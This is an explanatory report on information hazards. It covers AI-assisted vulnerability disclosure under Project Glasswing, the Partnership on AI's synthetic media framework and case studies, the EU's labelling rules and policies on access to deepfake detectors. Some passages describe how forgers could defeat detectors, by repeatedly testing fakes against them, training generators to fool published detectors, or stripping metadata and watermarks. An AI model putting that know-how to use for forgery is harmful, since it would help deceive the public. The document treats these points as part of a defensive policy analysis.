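The threat of publication gives a company that would prefer to ignore the flaw a reason to fix it. Secrecy protects users in the meantime, as long as nobody else finds the flaw. Anthropic shortened its limits on the period of secrecy because AI has made it more likely that someone else will.

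Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, is making a similar change. It will shorten its 90-day disclosure deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year.

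The two companies disagree about whether to wait after a patch before publishing the technical details of a flaw. Silvanovich argues that waiting no longer serves a purpose, because attackers with AI can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately, and that it gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic still waits 30 days. Silvanovich is probably right about skilled attackers, but a full technical account could still help people who can't work out the flaw from the patch, even with a model. Waiting protects against them, as long as users don't delay the update because of it.

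### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview and used coordinated disclosure for the flaws the model found. TechInformed's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing to prevent AI driven cyberattacks* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic said it had no plans to make the model generally available.

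Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers to give the software industry time to prepare, according to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. This allowed more control than the staged release of GPT-2, because Anthropic kept the weights and could end a partner's access. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme to create three tiers of access, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

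But a company can't revoke what people have already learned from its model. Each flaw that Mythos Preview found was an information hazard until somebody fixed it, and there were soon far more flaws than people could deal with. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that its models had found over 29,000 possible flaws in six months, of which people had checked about 6,000.

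Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports to open-source projects. The security company VulnCheck, a persistent critic of Glasswing, reviewed the ledger as it stood on 2 November and counted 217 flaws marked fixed, about 4% of the total, and 4,866 more reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) put the early September count at 202 fixed and 2,096 reported. The number waiting had therefore more than doubled by November, while the ledger recorded 15 more fixes.

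The true number of fixes is higher than the 217 in Anthropic's ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice that number, and notes that Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own software. Anthropic later counted 629 confirmed patches among 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, or about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). VulnCheck also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which is unfair because most of those findings were candidates that nobody had yet checked or reported.

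Even at 12%, most of the reported flaws had no confirmed patch, which is a problem for any fixed publication deadline. Deadlines work well on a company that has the staff to fix a flaw but would rather do something else. They don't help a volunteer with 50 reports, who can't work faster just because the flaws will become public in 30 days. If a flaw is still unpatched when the time runs out, the finder must either publish something attackers can use or break its own rule.

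Anthropic had not published some serious flaws that remained unfixed after the old 90-day limit. It gave their maintainers another 30 days and said it would start publishing those still unfixed on 1 January 2027. If the backlog is still close to its November size then, applying the rule strictly could reveal many unfixed flaws to attackers at once.

Longer deadlines have a drawback too, because other people keep finding the same flaws. Between September and November, the number of entries marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to more than 1,600. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that others were finding the flaws before they were fixed. Some of the increase may only reflect how rarely Anthropic updates the ledger, but it is consistent with what the Linux developers have seen.

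The finder can control how many flaws it reports at a time. It could report the most dangerous first, send a tested patch with each, and hold back the rest until the maintainers catch up. Holding flaws back carries the same risk of rediscovery, but the maintainers would at least spend their time on the flaws that matter most. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says many partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches.

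Anthropic's new scanning service checks only projects that sign up, so maintainers can decide whether they want its reports. The service doesn't necessarily save them work. VulnCheck found that the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 reports from the scanner. The curl developers decided that 19 were not security flaws, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine.

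## The Partnership on AI's framework for synthetic media

The Partnership on AI's framework for synthetic media recommends practices for the companies that build video generators, the people who use them to make clips, and the broadcasters and social networks that carry the clips to the public. None of these groups can control a fake video alone, whereas Anthropic could decide by itself who used Claude Mythos Preview because it kept the weights.

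Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM founded the Partnership in 2016, and Apple joined in 2017. Leibowicz (2025), in *Regulating Reality*, counts more than 120 partner organisations, including OpenAI and the American Civil Liberties Union. Most are civil society groups. Companies donate to the Partnership, foundations provide a growing share of its money, and public benefit groups pay nothing. Some critics think it is too close to industry, and Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020. One civil society participant told Leibowicz that the Partnership was "ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy" but kept "just enough distance". Leibowicz works at the Partnership and led the framework project, so this is an insider's study, although ten of the 23 interviewees were government policymakers who had taken no part in the project.

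The Partnership began bringing people together to discuss AI-generated media in 2019 and spent 2022 drafting the framework. It published *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* in February 2023, after feedback from more than 100 stakeholders. On the framework's website, the Partnership says that more than 50 organisations helped to refine the text, and that a steering committee and a working group each met every two weeks. The Partnership settled most questions of wording itself and deliberately limited the role of policymakers.

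Ten organisations backed the framework at its launch, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI Celebrates 1-Year Anniversary of Synthetic Media Framework*. They were Adobe, OpenAI, TikTok, the BBC, Canada's CBC/Radio-Canada, the dating app Bumble, the human rights organisation WITNESS, and three startups that generate video or voices (D-ID, Synthesia and Respeecher). Meta and Microsoft joined in June 2023. Google, Meedan, Code for Africa, Thorn, Truepic and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI brought the total to 18.

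### Roles and duties

The framework covers images, audio and video that someone has generated or modified, usually with AI. It isn't mainly about text. It concentrates on realistic media but recognises that crude fakes can also do harm, for example in the abuse of intimate images. Three of its 20 practices apply to everyone, including working together against harmful uses. The rest depend on an organisation's role, and one organisation can have several roles.

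| Role | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Tool companies, open-source developers, academic researchers, app stores | Explain what a tool can do and its risks; publish rules for its use; embed signals of origin in what it produces |
| Creator | Studios, artists, activists, hobbyists | Be open about how they obtained consent; tell audiences about synthetic elements |
| Distributor that chooses what it shows | Broadcasters, newspapers | Label synthetic media clearly; check consent to distribution; correct mistakes promptly |
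| Distributor that hosts other people's content | Social networks | Look for harmful synthetic media; label it, show it to fewer people or remove it; explain the rules to users |

Three ideas recur in these duties. Consent means the people whose faces or voices appear have agreed to their use, with an exception for reasonable artistic, satirical or expressive uses. Transparency means being open about what the technology can do and how an organisation uses it. Disclosure means revealing that a piece of media is synthetic.

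Disclosure can be direct or indirect. Direct disclosure is something the audience can see or hear, such as a caption, a visible watermark or a narrator's announcement. Indirect disclosure is a signal inside the file that software can read. One example is an invisible watermark, which slightly alters the image or sound. Another is metadata that records how someone made or edited the file and carries a cryptographic signature so that others can detect tampering. The best-known standard for signed metadata is C2PA, which grew out of a project that Adobe, Microsoft, Twitter and *The New York Times* led in 2020.

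The framework's wording is loose enough that two companies could do very different amounts of work and both say they follow it. Builders should "make best efforts" to embed signals and "take steps" to offer ways to disclose synthetic media, and platforms should use "reasonable" methods to find harmful fakes.

### One video from tool to platform

Suppose a charity wants a refugee to tell her story on camera without revealing who she is. It uses a startup's software to give her a different face and voice. If everyone followed the framework, the video would travel like this:

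1. The startup, as the builder, publishes rules on acceptable uses and tells the charity what the software can do and what could go wrong. The software embeds a watermark or signed metadata in the video and gives the charity a way to add a visible label.
2. The charity, as the creator, obtains the woman's informed consent and explains publicly how it did so. It also adds a caption saying that her face and voice are synthetic, since viewers would otherwise misunderstand what they were watching.
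3. A television news programme decides to show the video. It checks that the woman and the charity have agreed to the broadcast, because consent to making the video doesn't cover distributing it. It labels the video clearly enough that no reasonable viewer could take the face for a real one.
4. Somebody copies the video, crops out the caption and posts it on a social network with a false story about the woman. The network looks for such material with technical tools and reports from users. Once it knows about the clip, it labels it, shows it to fewer people or removes it.

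The last step is the hardest. The person who posted the copy also counts as a creator, but probably has no interest in the framework. The copy has lost its caption and may have lost its metadata. The framework asks distributors to disclose synthetic content only when they "confidently detect" it, so a network that isn't sure has no duty to label the clip. The false story might therefore still spread even if every organisation in the example did what the framework asks.

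### Norms without enforcement

Supporters agree to publish a case study each year and to join a "community of practice", where they discuss real cases. The Partnership doesn't audit or certify anyone. It compares the framework to "a constitution, not a set of laws". It planned to review the text every year, with an extra review whenever its steering committee wanted one.

The Partnership intended the case studies to provide some accountability. *From Principles to Practices* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2024) explains that the Partnership couldn't force supporters to follow the guidelines but could insist that they report on them. Civil society groups could then hold a company to what it had reported.

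The first 11 case studies follow a common template, Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media Case Study*. Google, Meta and Microsoft later answered a separate one. Under the common template, each organisation must describe the possible harm, the kinds of disclosure it used and the obstacles it failed to overcome. It must also say whether it can measure if its disclosures work, which is probably the template's best question. But supporters choose their own subject and need only discuss the principles that apply to it, so a company can describe its general policy or pick a decision that makes it look careful. Leibowicz and Cardona say the Partnership pressed supporters for more detail.

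The case studies did not continue on a yearly schedule. The Partnership published ten from supporters and one of its own in March 2024, five more from supporters that November, and the last three later, making one for each of the 18 supporters. In *From Deepfakes to Disclosure*, the Partnership announced that the collection was ending "in its current format" and promised to put the lessons into the framework within months. It put them into a separate set of recommendations instead, and its website lists all 18 case studies beside the same 20 practices it published in 2023.

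### Two broadcasters and a hidden face

The most useful pair of case studies deals with the same problem as the refugee example. The BBC and CBC News both wanted to interview people who needed to stay anonymous, but they reached opposite decisions.

In the Partnership's *How the BBC used face swapping to anonymize interviewees* (2024), the BBC describes a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous, whose members don't reveal their identities outside meetings. Blurring so many faces would have made the programme hard to watch, and the producers worried that viewers associate blurred faces with criminals. With the interviewees' consent, they replaced the faces with synthetic ones. They disclosed this at no added cost, through narration at the start and a caption saying "Faces have been digitally altered" whenever an interviewee appeared.

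CBC News was preparing a report on romance fraud. One victim, a teacher who had lost tens of thousands of dollars, would speak only if nobody could recognise him. The production team found software that would turn him into a virtual person of about the same age while keeping his tone and emotions, but CBC's standards office refused to allow this. According to the Partnership's *How CBC News decided against using AI* (2024), the office didn't know what the software company would do with the original footage. It also couldn't rule out that the invented face would resemble a real person, or that some combination of features would identify the teacher. The office disliked creating fake identities at all, because viewers form impressions of a person's character from a face even when they know it is false.

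CBC's own standards were stricter than the framework, and it later told its journalists not to use AI to generate voices or likenesses for confidential sources. It would keep using blurring, silhouettes and altered voices, which audiences already understand.

The two broadcasters disagreed about whether viewers who see a label understand what they are looking at, a question that could be tested. CBC thought some would be confused and said it had no data on this. The BBC thought its notices were clear enough but had not assessed whether viewers understood them. The framework allows either decision, which is reasonable while nobody knows the answer. Both broadcasters would have learned more from an experiment with a few hundred viewers than they could from a shared set of principles.

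The BBC broadcast its programme in December 2022, before the framework was finalised, so the framework can't have caused any disclosure in the programme. The BBC did gain a way to think through future cases. For instance, it asked whether the easy availability of new faces might lead producers to grant anonymity to people they should press to speak openly.

### OpenAI changes its mind about provenance

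OpenAI's case study begins with a failed classifier, a program the company released in January 2023 to estimate whether AI had written a piece of text. OpenAI withdrew it that July because it was often wrong and because people might rely on it for important decisions despite the warnings. Text falls outside the framework's main scope, but the company drew a lesson for images, that users may ignore a tool's stated limitations.

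The Partnership's *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL·E image* (2024) describes how OpenAI considered signed metadata, invisible watermarks and another classifier for its image generator DALL·E 3. Anyone can remove metadata by taking a screenshot, and OpenAI thought a motivated person could get round the watermarks of the time fairly easily too. In early internal tests, the classifier correctly identified whether DALL·E had made an image more than 99% of the time, and more than 95% of the time after common changes such as cropping. OpenAI planned to give the classifier to a small group of trusted testers first, so the public couldn't use it.

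OpenAI complained that the framework didn't help with this trade-off because its practices for builders "do not engage in discussion of potential trade-offs or downsides" and do not specify who should have access to such a tool.

OpenAI soon adopted the methods it had doubted. Its *Advancing content provenance* says that the company began adding Content Credentials, signed metadata based on C2PA, to DALL·E 3 images in 2024. In 2026 it added SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, and previewed a public tool for checking whether an image came from OpenAI. Using both signals makes sense because a screenshot that removes the metadata may leave the watermark in place. The framework may not have persuaded OpenAI to make these changes, since the company had also promised the White House in July 2023 that it would develop provenance or watermarking for images and audio.

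### Consent from people who can't give it

The hardest questions about consent came from projects about the dead and the missing. In 2021 D-ID animated photographs of five women killed by domestic violence in Israel, so that they appeared to tell their own stories. In the Partnership's *How AI video company D-ID received consent to digitally resurrect victims*, the company says it sought consent from the closest relatives it could reach and left out any woman whose family disagreed about taking part. The families helped write the scripts. Each animated woman said "I was", followed by her name, and the website and social media posts carried disclaimers.

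The framework called for informed consent from the person shown but did not address people who had died. D-ID reports that the framework "didn't fundamentally alter" the company's procedures, but credits it with prompting a re-examination of its policies on sensitive subjects. The project was already two years old when the framework appeared, so the case study is a judgment in hindsight and does not show the framework guiding a decision.

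WITNESS looked at creative projects about people who had been killed or kidnapped. It warned that a well-intentioned project can still hurt people if the artist doesn't get consent beforehand or doesn't make clear that the images are synthetic. It proposed adding a line to the framework to encourage creators to seek consent whenever they put a real person's likeness into an AI system or generate one with it. WITNESS didn't want this to be compulsory, because consent is sometimes impossible to obtain or irrelevant.

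These two cases changed the Partnership's advice. Leibowicz and Cardona (2025), in *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media*, recommend consulting relatives, estates or advocacy organisations when the subject is dead, missing or vulnerable. They also recommend seeking consent to use a real person's likeness even if the source material is already public.

### What the case studies taught about labels

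Platforms can label synthetic media more easily if builders mark it first. TikTok and Bumble told the Partnership that wider use of watermarks or signed metadata would help them. Builders can also stop some harmful material before it reaches a platform. Synthesia checks videos when customers make them, and it described its difficulties with a "gray zone" that includes some videos about sexual health and cryptocurrency. The Partnership wants more companies to publish such borderline decisions, but doubts that voluntary commitments will be enough.

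Labels identifying content as AI-made turned out to be less informative than they sound. A photographer may use AI to correct the colours in an honest picture, and a dishonest clip may involve no AI. People also draw unintended conclusions from labels. In its research, Google considered the risk that once some content carries an AI label, viewers will assume that unlabelled content is authentic. It also considered the "liar's dividend", the advantage a dishonest person gains by dismissing real footage as fake.

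The 2025 recommendations call for information about the origin of all media, including authentic recordings. They include prominent labels for high-risk content, subtler labels for other content, and an agreed standard for which edits matter. They also call for companies to test labels on users. This approach is better than a plain "AI-generated" notice, but it takes much more work. A viewer scrolling through short videos also may not open a panel to read where each one came from.

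Labels also do nothing about harm that doesn't depend on deception. Stanford researchers concluded in a case study that direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated sexual images of children. Code for Africa examined a video of the South African flag burning, which a political party distributed weeks before the 2024 election. The president called the video treasonous. A label might have calmed some outraged voters, but the Partnership accepts that the case's recommendations wouldn't have stopped the party from making the video.

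### Where the framework touches information hazards

The framework is mainly about people whom synthetic media might deceive or humiliate. It contains little about people who might learn how to make better fakes, and its full text never uses the term "information hazard". A few of its provisions nevertheless affect how hazardous knowledge spreads, and they all lean towards openness.

Under Practice 4, builders should be open with users about their tools' capabilities, limitations and risks. A company that discloses how little audio its software needs to clone a voice informs fraudsters as well as banks. The disclosure is usually still worthwhile, because a fraudster can find this out by trying the software and a bank may not think to. Disclosing limitations takes more care, because a company that warns a newsroom its watermark may not survive editing could also give people instructions for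 removing it if it lists the edits that work. The framework doesn't distinguish between the general warning and the detailed list.

Practice 8 goes further by asking builders to work on watermarks and signed provenance data that last, and to make these technologies "readily available to the broader community and provided open source". Open code lets small companies adopt a standard without paying for it, and lets outsiders find its faults. Publishing the code for signed metadata carries little risk, since it doesn't reveal the secret key that a company signs with. Publishing a watermark detector is riskier, because somebody with a copy can keep altering a fake until the detector no longer finds the watermark. OpenAI's decision to restrict its image classifier went against the spirit of this practice, and there is now a separate dispute over who should have such tools.

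Practice 7 supports research into what data companies should share, "while balancing considerations such as transparency and privacy preservation". It doesn't list misuse as a consideration, which is a little surprising because the Partnership's recommendations on publishing research had dealt with misuse two years earlier.

### Did it work?

Partnership on AI says the framework helped a dating app get better at authenticating profiles, a newsroom work out how AI risks fitted its existing standards, and a social media platform better explain synthetic media to its users. During these years, TikTok gave creators a switch for labelling their own AI-generated videos, and Adobe built Content Credentials into its image generator Firefly.

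It is much harder to say how many of these changes would have happened anyway. C2PA is older than the framework, governments were pressing for labels, and several of the case studies describe decisions that organisations had already taken. The evidence better supports the modest claim that the framework gave companies, newsrooms and campaigners a common vocabulary, and that the case studies recorded some reasoning that organisations normally keep to themselves.

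Neither the 2024 analysis nor the 2025 recommendations report whether fewer people were deceived by fakes, or whether supporters did better than similar companies that never joined. The Partnership calls its evidence a "limited sample". The sample is also presumably skewed towards careful organisations, because they are more likely to agree to publish an account of their own conduct. A company that makes its money from fake nude images has no reason to volunteer.

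The framework names open-source developers among the builders it addresses, but none of the 18 supporters is mainly known for an open-source image or voice generator. This is a serious gap because D-ID or Synthesia can refuse a customer and mark every video that leaves its servers, but a person who runs an open-weight generator at home can switch off the marking without any company seeing the result. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* makes a similar point about OpenAI, whose measures "will do nothing to address images from less scrupulous sources".

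An industry participant who had worked on voluntary commitments told Leibowicz they were "not effective at motivating action of any kind", though helpful for understanding why companies sign. One policymaker called them "all bogus". Other interviewees valued them as a first step, because a voluntary body can agree on a norm and try it out before a legislature acts.

Leibowicz defended the framework in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?*, saying that it "doesn't replace regulation or policymaker activity" and that the Partnership wanted to get ahead of that work. Leibowicz and Cardona concede that technology companies often promote voluntary governance to keep regulation away, but they answer that the case studies give legislators practices that somebody has already tried. This is a fair reply to the charge that the framework lacks enforcement,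 as long as legislation follows.

### From norm to law in the European Union

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has imposed marking and labelling duties since 2 August 2026. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, divides these duties between providers, who supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them. Providers must mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form so that others can detect it as artificial. Deployers must label deepfakes and some AI-generated text. Breaking these rules carries penalties under Article 99.

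The law states the duties but leaves open much of how to meet them. On 10 June 2026 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to fill in the detail. Independent experts wrote it in a multi-stakeholder process that the Commission coordinated, according to Garina's *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (2026). Providers who sign agree to combine signed metadata with invisible watermarks, which is close to the approach OpenAI eventually adopted.

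The code also addresses two worries raised in the Partnership's case studies. Respeecher had feared that an obvious label on a synthetic voice would spoil a film. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* reports that signatories may label artistic works without hampering people's enjoyment of them. Media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures where the law exempts AI-generated text that an editor has reviewed and taken responsibility for.

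| What the framework asks | What Article 50 requires | What it leaves voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Builders embed signals of origin | Providers must mark AI output so that machines can detect it | Following the code's particular method |
| Creators tell audiences about synthetic elements | Deployers must label deepfakes and some text | Labelling synthetic media that isn't a deepfake |
| Creators and newsrooms obtain consent | Nothing | All of it |
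| Builders explain their tools' abilities and risks to users | Nothing of this breadth | Most of it |
| Platforms act on harmful fakes that users post | Nothing, unless the platform itself supplies or uses the AI | All of it |

Other laws, such as those on privacy and online platforms, cover some of the same issues. But Article 50 adopted the framework's ideas about disclosure and omitted consent.

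About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. They work in fields including telecoms, education and retail, and about half are small and new companies. Providers and deployers sign separate sections. Companies that make marking or detection tools can also sign the providers' section, although the legal duty doesn't apply to them. OpenAI announced its support for the code when it came out.

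Companies can choose whether to sign, but they must comply with Article 50 either way. eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* explains that signatories may find it easier to show that they comply, while other companies may have to prove it case by case. This gives companies a practical reason to sign that the Partnership could not offer for its own framework.

Experts warned in Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine enforcement. The Commission's signing instructions cover systems that are free to use, so the makers of free generators can sign, and some may. But their signatures won't bind a forger who downloads the model and disables its watermarking before making any images.

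## Who should have tools that detect synthetic media

When OpenAI restricted access to its image classifier, it kept the tool from most newsrooms as well as from forgers, who could have used it to check their fakes before posting them. The more widely a detector is available, the easier it becomes to circumvent, a problem that *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) calls the detection dilemma.

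The paper draws on three one-hour workshops with ten people, who then had three weeks to comment. Three of them worked in research and development at global media organisations, three worked at large technology companies, and two were machine learning researchers. The other two were experts on human rights and the global threats from synthetic media. The paper reports the informed opinions of this small group rather than measurements.

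Leibowicz and colleagues invented six characters to represent people who might defeat a detector. Bully Bob is a teenager who makes embarrassing fakes of schoolmates and needs them to stay online for only a few hours. Propagandist Paul makes political fakes with consumer apps and exchanges tips with like-minded colleagues. Market-manipulator Mike might need to fool trading software for only a fraction of a second. Nation-state Nancy works in military intelligence with a staff of excellent researchers.

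The other two mean no harm. Researcher Roberta publishes ways to defeat detectors because she thinks this leads to better detectors. Open Ophelia, a student, builds Roberta's code into free video software, which Paul and Bob can then use. Restricting a detector may not stop Nancy, who can steal it or build her own, but it can keep Roberta and Ophelia from accidentally helping Paul and Bob.

### What each method must keep secret

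A trained detector is a model that has learned from examples to recognise the traces AI leaves in an image, recording or video. It needs no cooperation from whoever made the fake. But it works only while forgers can't study it closely, so its owner has to protect the weights and limit how often strangers can use it. Developers can also improve a generator by training it to fool a detector, so a published detector can help people make more realistic fakes.

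A watermark detector looks for a deliberately added signal. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system, in which one model, the encoder, adds an invisible pattern to a finished image and another, the decoder, later looks for it. Google has to protect both models and any secret keys from attackers who want to remove the watermark from a fake, or to add it to a genuine photograph so that people will dismiss the photograph as AI-generated.

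Google can update the decoder at any time, but images already online keep their original watermark. A weakness in the encoder can therefore last as long as the images do. Sharing the system with other companies also adds some risk, because they can compare images with and without the watermark.

Signed metadata, such as C2PA's Content Credentials, needs much less secrecy because only the signing key has to stay private, so the detection dilemma hardly arises. Under the EU's code of practice, signatories are to keep their private keys confidential, except for generators that run on a user's own computer and can't store a key safely. But metadata is easily lost, often by accident, as Gowal and colleagues note.

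Signed metadata can also support the claim that a recording is real. Google says its Pixel 10 was the first smartphone to add Content Credentials to photographs in its built-in camera app. This could help someone who films police violence, provided they own a suitable phone and the metadata doesn't expose them. The other two methods can't confirm that a clip is authentic, because a clip that passes may still have come from an unfamiliar generator or one that adds no watermark.

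### Four ways to give access

| Who gets the detector | Who is protected | Who is left out | What a forger can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, through a public tool with limits | Anyone who thinks to check a clip | People who can't read the tool's language or have too many clips to check | Test a few fakes at a time |
| Vetted journalists and researchers | The audiences of established newsrooms | Freelancers, small newsrooms and human rights groups that nobody has vetted | Steal an approved user's account |
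| Platforms only | People who use those platforms | People who receive the clip elsewhere, and outsiders who want to check the platform's decision | Post fakes and see which ones the platform labels |
| Everyone, through published code and weights | Groups with the staff and computers to run and improve the detector | Everyone who relies on it after forgers have adapted | Study and test it without limit |

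Limits on use matter because even a very good detector makes mistakes. Leibowicz and colleagues calculate that a forger facing a detector that is 99.9% accurate would need to try about 1,000 variations of a fake, on average, to get one through. This assumes each attempt has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of success. A limit of a few checks a day would make the process very slow for someone with one account, but less so for someone with many.

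A platform can reveal a lot about its detector without letting anyone query it directly. If it labels a fake immediately, the forger learns that this version failed. Labelling the fake later reveals less, and publishing only the total number of fakes reveals nothing about any particular one. But delay leaves a harmful clip unlabelled while people are sharing it, and the forger only needs it to go unlabelled for that long.

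As a compromise, researchers can describe a detector's design but withhold its weights. Only people with enough data, computing power and skill can then rebuild it. This helps large companies and Nancy much more than it helps a local newspaper.

Leibowicz and colleagues conclude that there is no "best" approach. They suggest giving the strongest detectors to a few trusted organisations and weaker ones to civil society groups, which would vet journalists and other users in their own networks. If a clip could do serious harm, these groups would pass it up to someone with a better detector. This is a form of structured access, and a detector's owner could withdraw access from anyone who misused the tool.

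Restricting access to detectors would require money for vetting and training. Leibowicz and colleagues warn that without enough investment, restrictions might preserve good detectors for rich countries and leave poorer ones with little access. They acknowledge that some people might still prefer this to useless detectors everywhere. A group that risks losing its own access also has a reason to turn away a small newsroom it doesn't know.

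Leibowicz and colleagues also suggest an externally funded forensic service that could examine clips for newsrooms that have no detector. This would avoid some of this difficulty, because a reporter would need only the result, not the tool. The service would have to work quickly, in the reporter's language, and with experts who know the local context. They point out that people can sometimes expose a fake from facts such as where a politician was that day.

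### Why users need the error rates

Suppose a platform checks 10,000 clips, of which 1% are synthetic, with a detector that catches 90% of synthetic clips and wrongly flags 5% of authentic ones. It flags 90 of the 100 synthetic clips and 495 of the 9,900 authentic ones, so only about 15% of its 585 flags are correct.

The result depends heavily on which clips people check and how often the detector wrongly flags real ones:

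| Synthetic clips among 10,000 | Authentic clips wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 50% | 5% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90 | About 10 | 90% |

The second row might describe a fact-checker who examines only suspicious clips. The detector's alarm gives this person fairly strong evidence, though it is nearly useless as proof on a whole platform. In both cases, an alarm multiplies the odds that a clip is synthetic by 18, which is the detection rate of 90% divided by the false-alarm rate of 5%. Users need both rates to make this calculation, and a claim that the detector is "90% accurate" doesn't supply them.

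False alarms can do as much damage as missed fakes. If one of the 495 wrongly flagged clips showed soldiers killing civilians, the army could cite the detector to dismiss the clip as fake. Human rights groups want detectors partly to protect real evidence from such claims, so they care especially about the false alarm rate.

A company can publish both rates without revealing how its detector works. It should also say what it tested, because performance can fall sharply on unfamiliar material. In a 2020 competition that Facebook funded, the entry that ranked first on videos Facebook had made for the test got about 83% right. On videos from real users, it got about 57% right and ranked 905th. The best entry on the users' videos got about 65% right, compared with 50% for random guessing, even though nobody had made those videos to defeat a detector. Detectors and generators have changed a great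 deal since then, but a company's own test can still overstate its detector's accuracy.

More detailed results should be shared with some care. Reporters should know whether a detector struggles with compressed video or noisy recordings, since much of what they receive is poor quality. A ranked list of attacks that defeat the detector would help forgers more than reporters. The company could publish the results for ordinary conditions and share the attack results with independent testers under a confidentiality agreement.

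### Who has access in 2026

Google widened access to its watermark detector in stages. In May 2025 it announced a portal called SynthID Detector (Kohli, 2025, *SynthID Detector*) and let selected journalists and researchers test it. That November it let everyone check images in its Gemini app (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). It opened the portal to the public on 6 October 2026.

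Google's SynthID Detector portal can find watermarks in media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that Apple is due to follow. Google limits the number of checks per day and bans bulk checking by software, which makes it harder for forgers to test their fakes repeatedly. It also warns users that the portal is "not a general AI detector".

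Gowal and colleagues calibrated the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners so that it wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked images. This version still found 99.72% of watermarks when they applied common edits at their harshest settings. These results come from Google's own researchers and don't describe the public portal. Rijo found no accuracy rates in the portal's documents.

An image can be AI-generated even if a watermark check finds nothing. In an independent test, *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) ran the SynthID check on 200 images that people had made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and shared on X. The check found a watermark in 36 of them (18%) and raised no false alarms. OpenAI was still introducing the watermark, and marked images first appeared in the sample on 25 April 2026, so most of the images had no watermark.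 The test therefore doesn't show how often SynthID misses a watermark that is present.

The same study ran several trained detectors on the images. One raised very few false alarms but caught fewer synthetic images than any other, because it was poorly calibrated for this kind of material. Another caught the largest number of images that all the other methods missed. A newsroom would probably do better with several detectors than with one, as long as it knew how often each raised false alarms.

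Other companies released detectors over the summer, and the European Broadcasting Union reviewed them (EBU, 2026). Meta and TikTok opened tools that look for signals from their own products. A Reuters test in July found that Meta's tool missed some of Meta's own images after ordinary editing. Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector looks for general traces of AI and doesn't need a watermark. Nvidia intends it for broadcasters, news agencies and content moderators and gives the public only a demonstration version, which produced mixed results for the EBU.

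This division makes sense given the detection dilemma. A company can let others use a watermark detector fairly safely if it limits use and keeps the models on its own servers. A trained detector has no deliberately embedded signal to detect, so forgers have more to gain from learning which traces it relies on.

Since 2 August 2026, the *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) has required companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users to offer the public a free tool that recognises images, audio and video made by those generators. Companies may restrict access to address "demonstrable risks" to the security or integrity of their systems. From 2027, large platforms must show users any standard provenance data attached to a post, and websites that offer generators for download must not knowingly host ones that omit the hidden marks the law requires. Cameras and phones first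 produced for sale in the state from 2028 must add provenance data by default where technically feasible.

The EU's code of practice explains in more detail how companies can meet their duties under Article 50. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to the European Commission. Signatories must offer free detection, and must let the public use the detector if the public may see the generator's output. Media organisations, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups must get free access "without any restriction on the volume of requests". The SynthID portal has daily limits, so Google needs another way to give these groups unlimited access. Unlimited accounts would be more valuable to steal, so companies would have to watch them for unusual activity.

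The code allows companies to reserve less reliable methods for verified experts. These include detectors for watermarks in text and trained detectors, which, according to the code, are not mature enough to meet the law's requirements. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public signal that shows which detector to use. Until then, someone with a suspicious clip may have to try one company's tool after another.

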